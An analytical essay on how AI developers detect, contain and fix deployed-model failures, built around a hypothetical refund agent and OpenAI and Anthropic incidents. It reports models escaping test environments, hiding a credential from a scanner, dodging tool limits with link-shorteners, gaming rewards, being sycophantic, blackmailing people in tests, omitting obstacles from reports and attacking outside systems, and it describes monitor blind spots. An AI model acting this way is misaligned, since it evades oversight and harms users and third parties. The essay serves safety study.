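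A filter lets the system keep working but has to recognise the problem every time. Anthropic built one that detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When the company checked its monitors against three past incidents, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was a simulation. Models also get round filters in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its tool for reading web pages.

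New instructions take effect immediately, but models respond to them differently. Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous, and making that evidence merely clearer had little effect. Clear limits on the task might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but a warning that the systems were real might not have stopped Mythos 5.

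A rollback restores a version that people know from use, but it can't reverse what the system has done. An OpenAI model published a research result that it should have kept inside the company. OpenAI soon withdrew the result, but six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it. Developers of open-weight models also can't recall the copies other people hold.

Developers can also roll back training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. Anthropic changed the training tasks before continuing, because the model could otherwise have learned the same habits again.

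### The GPT-4o rollback

Companies often use a fast repair to gain time for a slower one. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates:

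- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI starts to release the update, and finishes the next day.
- Sunday 27 April: After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the model is not behaving as it should. Late that night they change its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours because staff want to keep the service stable.

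Detection took about three days, the first containment a few hours, and the rollback another day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a response that took only days left a great many people exposed.

OpenAI could have avoided the episode. Some of its expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the update and later called the release the wrong decision.

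The likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The rollback removed all of them at once, so OpenAI didn't need to know which one was responsible. To prevent a repeat, it decided to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when other metrics look good.

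The rollback was easier to trust than a new fix would have been, because the public had already used the old version. But OpenAI published no rate of sycophantic responses for either version, so outsiders can't calculate how much Sunday night's prompt change reduced sycophancy or how much remained after the rollback.

### Who can stop the system

The person on duty at the refund company, including at night and at weekends, should have the power to suspend the agent without asking anyone. At the current rate, the thief would take another $960 during an hour spent trying to reach the finance director. An unnecessary one-hour pause delays about 1,400 requests, most of which can wait.

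The company can't pause for every alert, since its monitor produces about 1,000 false ones a month. It could instead require a pause after three confirmed unauthorised payments within an hour. At the usual rate of 10 such payments a month, three in an hour would almost never happen by chance.

Before anything goes wrong, the company must decide who may stop the system. During an incident, the evidence is usually incomplete and the people who depend on the system have reasons to keep it running. In June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a security alert led OpenAI staff to one of their own tests, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic AI developer and found nobody with a documented power to pause the system. A written rule should specify who may stop the system, how much of it they may stop, and the conditions for restarting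 it.

The rule for restarting should be stricter than the rule for stopping, because a mistaken restart can do more damage than a mistaken pause. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training tasks for about a month and rebuilt its process for reviewing them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating, and readmitted them only after they were fixed and had passed a new review. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training for longer, so decisions to overrule a warning need checking too.

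Some systems can stop automatically. For example, OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but it leaves the decision to the person who most wants the task finished. If an action could harm people other than the user, it is safer to end the task and alert someone else.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

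OpenAI built that monitor after a model designed to work alone for very long periods misbehaved during limited internal use. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their restricted environment, but this one often kept looking for a way out. In one case, it searched for a weakness for an hour and then published the research result. In another, it disguised a credential to hide it from a security scanner, and told the user what it was doing.

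OpenAI's controls mostly examined one action at a time, while the problem often lay in a series of actions that each looked acceptable. The company paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It added the monitor, which examines the whole session.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

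OpenAI then recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved, ran the model in them with the new safeguards, and restored limited access.

This is a sensible order of work, and few companies have described theirs so openly, but OpenAI gave almost no numbers for the results. It reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions, that the ones they missed were all "low-severity", and that no serious circumvention had appeared in the several weeks since access resumed. It also wrote that improving the model on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but gave no figure. It did not say how long the pause lasted, how many cases it replayed or how often the monitor interrupted harmless work.

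If OpenAI replayed 30 cases and the monitor caught every serious action, the monitor could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. The incident-free weeks may not show that the changes worked, either. If 1 session in 1,000 had involved a serious circumvention before the changes, OpenAI would have had a 14% chance of seeing none in the next 2,000 sessions even if the changes did nothing.

Whether a case is "low-severity" also depends on whether one counts only what happened or also what could have happened. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out and did nothing. To judge the case by what could have happened, one would need to know what else was running on that machine.

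OpenAI's fix also covered only part of the company. A week before it published its account, agents in one of its security tests were breaking into Hugging Face, and the automatic review system used in its products was not running on them. Anthropic had a similar gap. Its security work in spring 2026 covered internal agents but, by its own account, missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

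### Does the cause remain?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but argued that its repairs left the main problem in place, because the monitor catches attempts to get round restrictions without removing their cause. Mowshowitz doubts that the cause was forgotten instructions, and the disguised credential supports that doubt, since the model wrote that it was avoiding the scanner on purpose. A company that repeatedly patches the latest problem is, in Mowshowitz's words, "sitting on a time bomb", because the cause remains and more capable models will find routes that nobody has thought to monitor.

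Researchers can test part of this argument by training a model to avoid one kind of failure and measuring whether it also behaves better elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on older Claude models that sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in invented scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

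| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Examples of advising users on the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

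Training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. The model trained on giving advice did best in those audits, even though its training looked much less like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same limitation. After its developers trained it on test-like scenarios, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very different from those scenarios it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which they had not trained that way. A narrow fix can therefore do harm, because developers lose the warning that a failed test gives them while much of the problem remains.

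Training that taught models the reasons for good behaviour generalised further. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. But Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with smaller models, don't fully understand why their methods work, and acknowledge that their audits can't rule out dangerous behaviour in situations they didn't test.

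Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey was writing for Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models and had found that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which showed that carefully chosen training can improve behaviour broadly, not that it usually does. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values depending on the documents they had learned from beforehand, so a fix that works on one model needs to be tested again on the next.

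There is also evidence that fixes developed with little human effort can carry over to new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for 10 known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. This could greatly shorten repair, but only for failures that somebody can already measure. OpenAI, for example, had no test for its long-running model's failures until they happened.

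Finding the cause of a failure is often harder than finding a fix that helps. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of the worst one. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company found no single root cause, but on a held-out test, adding more alignment training reduced one of the behaviours involved, the tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

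Another experiment suggests that training is an earlier cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training. Removing such tasks from training is the kind of repair Mowshowitz wants, because it addresses what the model learned to pursue. But Anthropic was already removing them when its incidents happened, and it does not think cheating in training is the only cause.

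Mowshowitz is right that a better monitor isn't evidence of a better model. OpenAI should have reported how often the model attempted forbidden actions before and after retraining, separately from how many attempts the monitor caught. But a company can't leave a system unprotected until it understands the cause of a failure, and some causes may take years to find. Monitoring is a reasonable way to contain the problem in the meantime, provided the company doesn't record it as solved.

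### What a fix should pass

A fix should first work on cases its builders have not seen. The refund company can divide its past failures into two groups, give one to the engineers and keep the other for the final check. If the repaired agent fails none of 50 familiar cases but 15 of 50 unseen ones, the engineers have mostly taught it the familiar cases. The unseen group should include different kinds of failure as well as reworded versions of the same failure. Anthropic now also builds tests from other companies' incidents, along with tasks that have no permitted solution.

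Each case also needs several runs with and without the fix, because a model doesn't always repeat its mistakes. If the unfixed agent repeats a failure in 40% of replays, it will still complete five replays in a row without failing about 8% of the time.

The company then has to look for new failures. A stricter payment tool might refuse honest customers whose cards have expired. If wrongful refusals rise from 0.1% to 0.3% of tasks, 2,000 more customers a month don't get money they are owed. Testers should check the whole updated system, because GPT-4o became sycophantic through changes that had each looked good separately. They also need to look for behaviour nobody has listed. Later case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describe agents altering records and hiding changes to code, which a test for blackmail would not detect.

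The last requirement is a measured fall in the failure rate in use. For common failures, this can be confirmed quickly. The slow ledger caused 50 double refunds a month, or about five every three days. If repairing the ledger had no effect, there would be less than a 1% chance of finding no double refunds in the next three days.

Fixes for rare failures take much longer to check. Suppose a fix is meant to cut unauthorised payments from 10 a month to 5. If the fix did nothing, the company would still have about a 1 in 15 chance of counting 5 or fewer in the first month, but only about a 1 in 500 chance of counting 15 or fewer over three months, when the expected total would be 30.

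The comparison also needs a fair baseline. If the agent averages 10 unauthorised payments a month and the company acts only after a month with 15, it should expect about 10 the next month even if the fix is useless. The company should compare several months before and after the fix, count unauthorised payments the same way throughout, and use staged failures to check that the monitor still catches as many as before. Until it has that evidence, it should keep a temporary limit on what the agent can pay. If the number of requests is growing, a useless fix will cost more the longer the evidence takes to collect.

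## Calculating whether safety keeps pace with use

At launch, the refund company handles 1 million tasks a month. At 1 failure per 100,000 tasks, its agent makes 10 unauthorised payments. If customers like the service, it will handle more tasks, and the number of unauthorised payments will depend on how quickly the failure rate falls. The relation is

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average severity of a failure

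Suppose use doubles every d months and the failure rate halves every h months. After t months, use has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d) and the failure rate has shrunk by a factor of 2^(t/h). If severity stays the same, total harm has changed by a factor of

2^(t/d − t/h)

This equals 1 only when h = d, so harm stays level only if the failure rate halves as fast as use doubles. If the rate halves more slowly, harm doubles every dh/(h − d) months.

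The table shows the refund agent after a year in which use doubles every three months, reaching 16 million tasks a month.

| Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 tasks after a year | Unauthorised payments a month after a year | Total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1 | 160 | About 650 |
| Halves every six months | 0.25 | 40 | About 260 |
| Halves every three months | 0.06 | 10 | About 120 |

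An agent just inside the company's limit of 1 unauthorised payment per 100,000 tasks stays within it all year, even as the number of these payments rises to nearly 160 a month. If engineers halve the failure rate once and then stop, the monthly count is back where it started three months later.

Confirming a lower failure rate also takes more evidence. In the last row, the rate after a year is 1 in 1.6 million tasks. By the rule of three, the company needs about 4.8 million tasks without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than that. The live service handles that many in nine days, the same time it took to handle 300,000 at launch. Growth in use doesn't add tests before release, so the company has to run 16 times as many itself. Monitoring also gets harder. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, the monitor would raise about 16,000 false alerts a month while finding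 9 unauthorised payments, and checking the alerts would occupy 16 reviewers.

### The cost of a constant response time

Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes 1 failure per 10,000 tasks, and the company takes a week to stop it. At launch, the agent handles about 233,000 tasks in a week, so the fault causes about 23 failures. A year later, the same fault would cause about 373 failures in a week. To limit the failures to 23, the company would have to stop the fault within ten and a half hours, and after another year of such growth, within about 40 minutes.

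Part of the response gets faster automatically as use grows. If it takes five complaints before anyone suspects a fault, those five arrive in about a day and a half at launch and in a little over two hours a year later. But having more customers doesn't help a manager reach the finance director any faster. Delays like that shrink only if the company changes its procedures, for example by letting the person on duty suspend the agent.

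Some losses don't grow with use. The thief who collected $80 every five minutes was limited by his own speed, so he would take the same amount from a service 16 times as large. The company would lose more only if a larger service attracted more thieves.

### Severity, customers and new models

The calculation so far holds severity constant, but companies tend to give a system more authority once it seems to work. If the refund company raises its payment cap and the average unauthorised payment grows from $80 to $160, its losses double at the same failure rate. If use doubles every d months and severity doubles every s months, the failure rate has to halve every h months to keep harm level, where 1/h = 1/d + 1/s. With use doubling every three months and severity every twelve, the failure rate has to halve every 2.4 months.

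Nobody has a general measure of how severe AI failures are becoming, but there are signs that agents can do more damage. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI's estimate of the doubling time was eight months. Stopping an agent from attacking matters more when it can carry out a longer attack, even if it is no more likely to start one.

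New customers can raise the overall failure rate even when the agent improves at every kind of task. Suppose that at launch 90% of tasks concern the company's own goods and fail at a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, while 10% concern goods from outside sellers and fail at a rate of 5.5 per 100,000. The overall rate is 1 per 100,000. Over the next year, engineers halve both rates, but outside sellers grow to half of all tasks, so the overall rate rises to 1.5. The company should therefore publish rates for each kind of task as well as the total, because the total alone would hide the improvement.

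A new model can undo earlier improvements. If the company's fixes halve the failure rate every three months, but every six months it adopts a new model that doubles the rate, the rate halves only every six months overall. After a year, the agent makes 40 unauthorised payments a month instead of 10.

Something like this nearly happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, which studies biological risks, describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although comparable versions of its predecessor had refused them. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request in the test, and released the model on 17 November. Variants with the full set of production safeguards had refused throughout,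 so the system had lost only one layer of protection. OpenAI also acknowledged in its release summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), that resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, had declined during development.

### How fast use and models change

A service that kept doubling every three months would handle 256 times its original volume after two years, and few services could sustain that growth. Actual growth is hard to put into the formula because AI developers rarely publish how many tasks their systems perform. A count of weekly ChatGPT users, for example, doesn't measure how much each person asks for or how many actions agents take.

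The mileage of Waymo's robotaxis in California is better suited to this calculation. It grew 18% in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would double in just over a year. Collisions fell in the same quarter, so safety more than kept pace with use, but a single quarter is too short to establish a halving time.

The interval between models is easier to find. OpenAI published the safety documents for GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*) and for GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). At least GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 came out in between, so there was a new version about every ten weeks. In the eleven weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also published an update on two other models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra.

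The refund company would need to count for about three months to confirm that a fix had halved its unauthorised payments. If it adopted every new version of its model, the model would change before the count was finished. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, describe the same difficulty across the industry, where developers change their systems so quickly that it is hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on how well they work.

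### Is each generation safer?

Several published measurements suggest large improvements. The first row of the table compares two unnamed systems that AISI tested, released six months apart. The other rows compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra and come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests.

| Measure | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
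| Prompt injections that succeed within 15 tries | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Unauthorised transactions in difficult office tasks, without a confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| The same, with the confirmation policy that users get by default | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Serious flags per 100,000 simulated coding tasks | 135 | 63 |

A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests. The roughly fortyfold increase in the time needed to find one is based on only two data points about one heavily defended subject. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available ones. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097), so developers can't expect a more capable model to have better safeguards. The strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort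 the developer put into them.

That measurement also needs repeating, because methods of attack are changing. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can do this work, hours of expert labour are a poor measure of protection.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The figures in the table come from 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan. On OpenAI's own automated test, the attacks' success rate fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, compared with about threefold on Gray Swan's. Counting success over 15 tries instead of one explains little of the gap. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models against the same kind of automated attacker it uses in the test. Gray Swan's test is the better guide to how well a model will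 resist attackers outside OpenAI.

Neither result extends the longer series published by Bengio and colleagues, which covers major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. In that series, the attack success rate fell slightly, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Adding the 8.5% to the end of that series would show a large drop, but part of it would come from the change in attacks.

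The two rows on unauthorised transactions matter most for a company like the refund service. Without a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the new model made such transactions less than a fifth as often as the old one. With the policy, which applies for ordinary users, the new model's rate was only about 40% lower. Giving the old model the policy cut its rate from 38.0% to 7.4%, nearly as much as replacing the model without adding the policy. These tasks are deliberately difficult, so the rates are weak evidence of how often either model makes unauthorised transactions in ordinary use.

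The coding result is closer to real work because it comes from OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding tasks. A serious flag means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags and GPT-6 Astra 34, a difference far too large to be due to chance. If use doubled between the two releases, that improvement would be just enough to keep the total number of serious flags from rising. However, Astra's reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The improvement remained after removing the tasks where either model expressed such awareness, but this check can't account for awareness that a model didn't express. The judge also relied on the models' written reasoning, which Taylor and colleagues found is becoming weaker evidence.

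Two tests of similar behaviour suggest opposite trends. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. AISI simulated hard hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. AISI reports that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. Relying on only one of these tests could therefore lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about the trend.

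The next version brought no comparable improvement. According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading and the challenge grows. The formula supports part of that argument even if the tests are sound, since a constant failure rate means more failures as use grows.

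Failure rates in real use would be better evidence than any of these tests. OpenAI's researchers collected the best public series to check their deployment simulations. It is the best because the same judge counted the same behaviours in real ChatGPT conversations. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the five tabulated earlier all became more frequent between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This shows that newer versions can fail more often in ways that affect users, but not that GPT-5.4 was worse overall, because the five were not selected at random.

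OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards, because it changes the tests, the graders and the policies behind them. It can still track progress across cards by retesting the previous model whenever it changes a test. If a failure rate halves on one card and falls by a tenth on the next, multiplying the two ratios gives a rate 45% of the original. Statisticians link price indexes in the same way when the goods in the basket change. OpenAI already does some of this, and has published GPT-6 Astra's results on its updated alignment tests. The method assumes that the size of an improvement doesn't depend much on the test, but the prompt injection results show that it sometimes does.

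### How flying became safer

Commercial aviation is the clearest case of risk falling for decades while use grew. The figures, reported in MIT News' *Study*, come from Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
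| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk has halved about every ten years. Airlines carried roughly 300 million passengers in 1970 and, according to *Aviation Safety*, over 4 billion in 2017, so traffic doubled about every thirteen years. The risk halved faster than traffic doubled, so total deaths fell too. At the rates in the table, 1970's traffic would produce about 860 deaths a year and 2017's about 500.

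Actual counts vary widely around such averages. Only eight passengers died in accidents on scheduled flights in 2017. In the two safest groups of countries, 153 passengers died between 2018 and 2022, 123 of them in a single crash in China. Without that crash, the death rate in those countries would have been about a fifth as high. Barnett therefore compares decades. An AI developer that has had a good year should be similarly cautious about rare disasters.

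Barnett counts deaths per boarding because passengers want to know how likely they are to die when they board a flight. The series leaves out deaths from the spread of Covid-19 on aircraft, which the researchers report separately from accidents and attacks and estimate at about 4,760 worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. An industry can therefore become much better at preventing the harms it counts and still contribute to a new one.

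The study measured the trend but did not test what caused it. Barnett suggests a combination of new technology, such as systems that warn pilots of a possible collision, extensive training, and rigorous work by agencies such as the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The differences between countries support the idea that institutions matter. Passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest, although airlines around the world fly many of the same types of aircraft. The least safe group also roughly halved its risk, which suggests that safety improvements spread.

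AI developers can copy much of this, including the investigations and the shared reports of near misses, but aviation's pace of improvement would be too slow for the refund agent. The agent's use grows slightly more in one year than airlines' did in 47, so its engineers would have to halve its failure rate four times that year to keep up. Aviation's record shows that people can keep improving a complicated system for half a century, but it offers little reassurance that they can halve a failure rate every three months.

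### Constant risk or constant harm?

"Keeping pace with use" can mean that the risk of each use doesn't rise, or that total harm doesn't rise. The refund agent whose unauthorised payments rise from 10 to 160 a month meets the first standard but not the second.

The case for constant risk per use is that growth brings benefits as well as failures. A customer deciding whether to use the agent cares about the chance that it mishandles one request, and that chance doesn't depend on how many other people use it. The agent may also replace a less safe alternative. If the company's clerks made 3 unauthorised payments per 100,000 tasks, they would make 480 a month at the new volume, so the agent's 160 would be an improvement. Where Waymo's cars replace human drivers, for example, more Waymo miles mean more Waymo crashes but fewer injury crashes overall. A limit on Waymo's total crashes would then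 restrict the use of safer cars. This argument doesn't apply to miles that nobody would otherwise have driven, including some of those Waymo's cars drive empty.

The case for keeping total harm constant as use grows is that many of the people harmed never chose to take part. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's tests, and twice as many tests at the same escape rate would have doubled the danger to it. Police, hospitals and investigators also have limited capacity, which doesn't grow with a developer's number of users.

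Neither standard is strict enough for irreversible disasters. Their rate per task has to fall faster than use grows. Suppose a developer's agents handle 100 million tasks a month and each task has a 1 in 10 billion chance of causing such a disaster. The risk is 1% in the first month. If use doubles every three months and the risk per task stays constant, the chance of at least one disaster within a year is about 48%. If the risk per task falls as fast as use grows, the chance is 11% in the first year and about 70% over ten years.

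Constant risk per use is the better standard when the people at risk choose the service, benefit from it and would otherwise face a similar or greater risk. A limit on total harm is better when the harm falls on outsiders. Most systems cause some harm to both groups, so the refund company could keep its original promise and add a ceiling of 40 unauthorised payments a month. Below 4 million tasks a month, the promise is the stricter limit. At 16 million, the ceiling allows only 1 unauthorised payment per 400,000 tasks. If the company couldn't reduce its failure rate that far, it would have to take on new customers more slowly.

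## Letting safety evidence decide when to release

A company's promise to grow more slowly when the safety evidence is poor is hardest to keep once a new version is ready. The company has paid to develop it, customers are asking for it, and a rival may be about to release its own. A rule written in advance makes it harder for the company to talk itself into releasing the new version anyway. The table shows four such rules.

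| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | How someone can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold: dangerous abilities require stronger safeguards | Company leaders, usually advised by an internal safety group | Tests of what the model can do and how well the safeguards work | Leaders reject the advice or revise the threshold |
| Staged release: access widens in steps | The manager of the release | Failures among the users so far | The manager skips a step |
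| Automatic stop: activity halts at a set limit | A program, using a limit that people chose earlier | Live alerts or counts | The person on duty, or sometimes the user, lets it continue |
| Error budget: too many failures halt new releases | Product and reliability staff, who agree on the budget beforehand | Failures over recent weeks | A senior executive grants an exception |

### Capability thresholds

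A capability threshold can apply before anything has gone wrong, because it depends on what a model could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

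OpenAI's decision on whether to release a model starts with automated tests. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results, can ask experts for deeper study, and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A separate report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

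The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the group decides what is sufficient. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The companies' risk tolerances had the same gap. It is also unclear how many people at OpenAI now do this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

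The Critical threshold had its first real use that summer. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company tightened its controls, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In one expert-led test, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company judged its new safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September.

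The threshold led OpenAI to delay the release and restrict the model's most dangerous abilities. But the 2025 framework had not specified the Critical safeguards. OpenAI worked out many of the requirements while Astra's release was on hold, continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and then decided for itself that the model met the requirements. It published some evidence, such as a rise from 59% to 91.5% in the share of disallowed requests that the model refused in a jailbreak test. Nobody outside the company could judge whether 91.5% was enough, because no document had set a pass mark.

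### What competitors can change

All three leading companies leave room for competition to weaken their commitments. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit OpenAI, but the last one still ties its minimum safeguards to those of the least careful developer.

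Anthropic's earlier framework committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because Anthropic argues that one careful company cannot contain the risk by stopping. Google DeepMind attaches safeguards to "critical capability levels", and under its 2025 framework a company governance body approves a release once it finds the case for safety adequate. Google DeepMind also warns that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. OpenAI has a similar clause, which is the easiest of the three to check because the company has to announce when it uses it.

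### What a 1% release can catch

In a staged release, a company opens a new version to a few users and widens access as evidence comes in. Suppose the refund company starts with 1% of its customers, who bring 10,000 tasks a month. If the new version makes unauthorised payments at ten times the limit, or 1 per 10,000 tasks, it will make one a month on average. The chance of seeing none in the first month is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%.

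| Share of customers | Tasks a month | Chance of no failure, if the rate equals the limit | If it is 10 times the limit | If it is 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 3% | 30,000 | 74% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A clean month at 1% therefore rules out only a disastrous failure rate, but the small release still limits the harm from a faulty version. If the new version makes one wrong payment per 1,000 tasks, the company learns this from about 10 bad payments instead of 1,000. The small release also reveals other common faults. If the version wrongly refuses 0.3% of customers instead of the usual 0.1%, the company will see about 30 wrongful refusals, not the expected 10.

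The condition for widening access has to be a number, and "no failures" is a poor choice because, at the 10% stage, a version exactly at the limit has a 63% chance of making at least one unauthorised payment. The company could instead stop if it finds four or more unauthorised payments in the month. A version at the limit would then fail only 2% of the time, and one at ten times the limit would fail 99% of the time. But a version at three times the limit would still pass about two times in three.

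The stage must also last long enough for the evidence to arrive. If the month-end audit is the only check that finds some of these payments, a one-week stage is too short to catch them. The company should choose the customers at random, because employees and volunteers rarely try to steal refunds and a trial with them would provide little evidence about theft. Even a random 1% may include few thieves, and those few will have had little time to learn the new version's weaknesses.

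The company therefore still needs its other tests: a replay of about 300,000 past tasks to show whether the rate is near the limit, hired attackers to show what a thief could do, and a joint test with the warehouse program to reveal double refunds. It also needs the payment cap, whatever the tests show.

Some failures also appear only at scale. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages before the attack on Hugging Face, and a trial with a dozen agents might not have produced that behaviour.

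Finance staff should decide whether the new version has passed, not the manager who built it. Anyone who skips a stage should have to record the reason and sign it.
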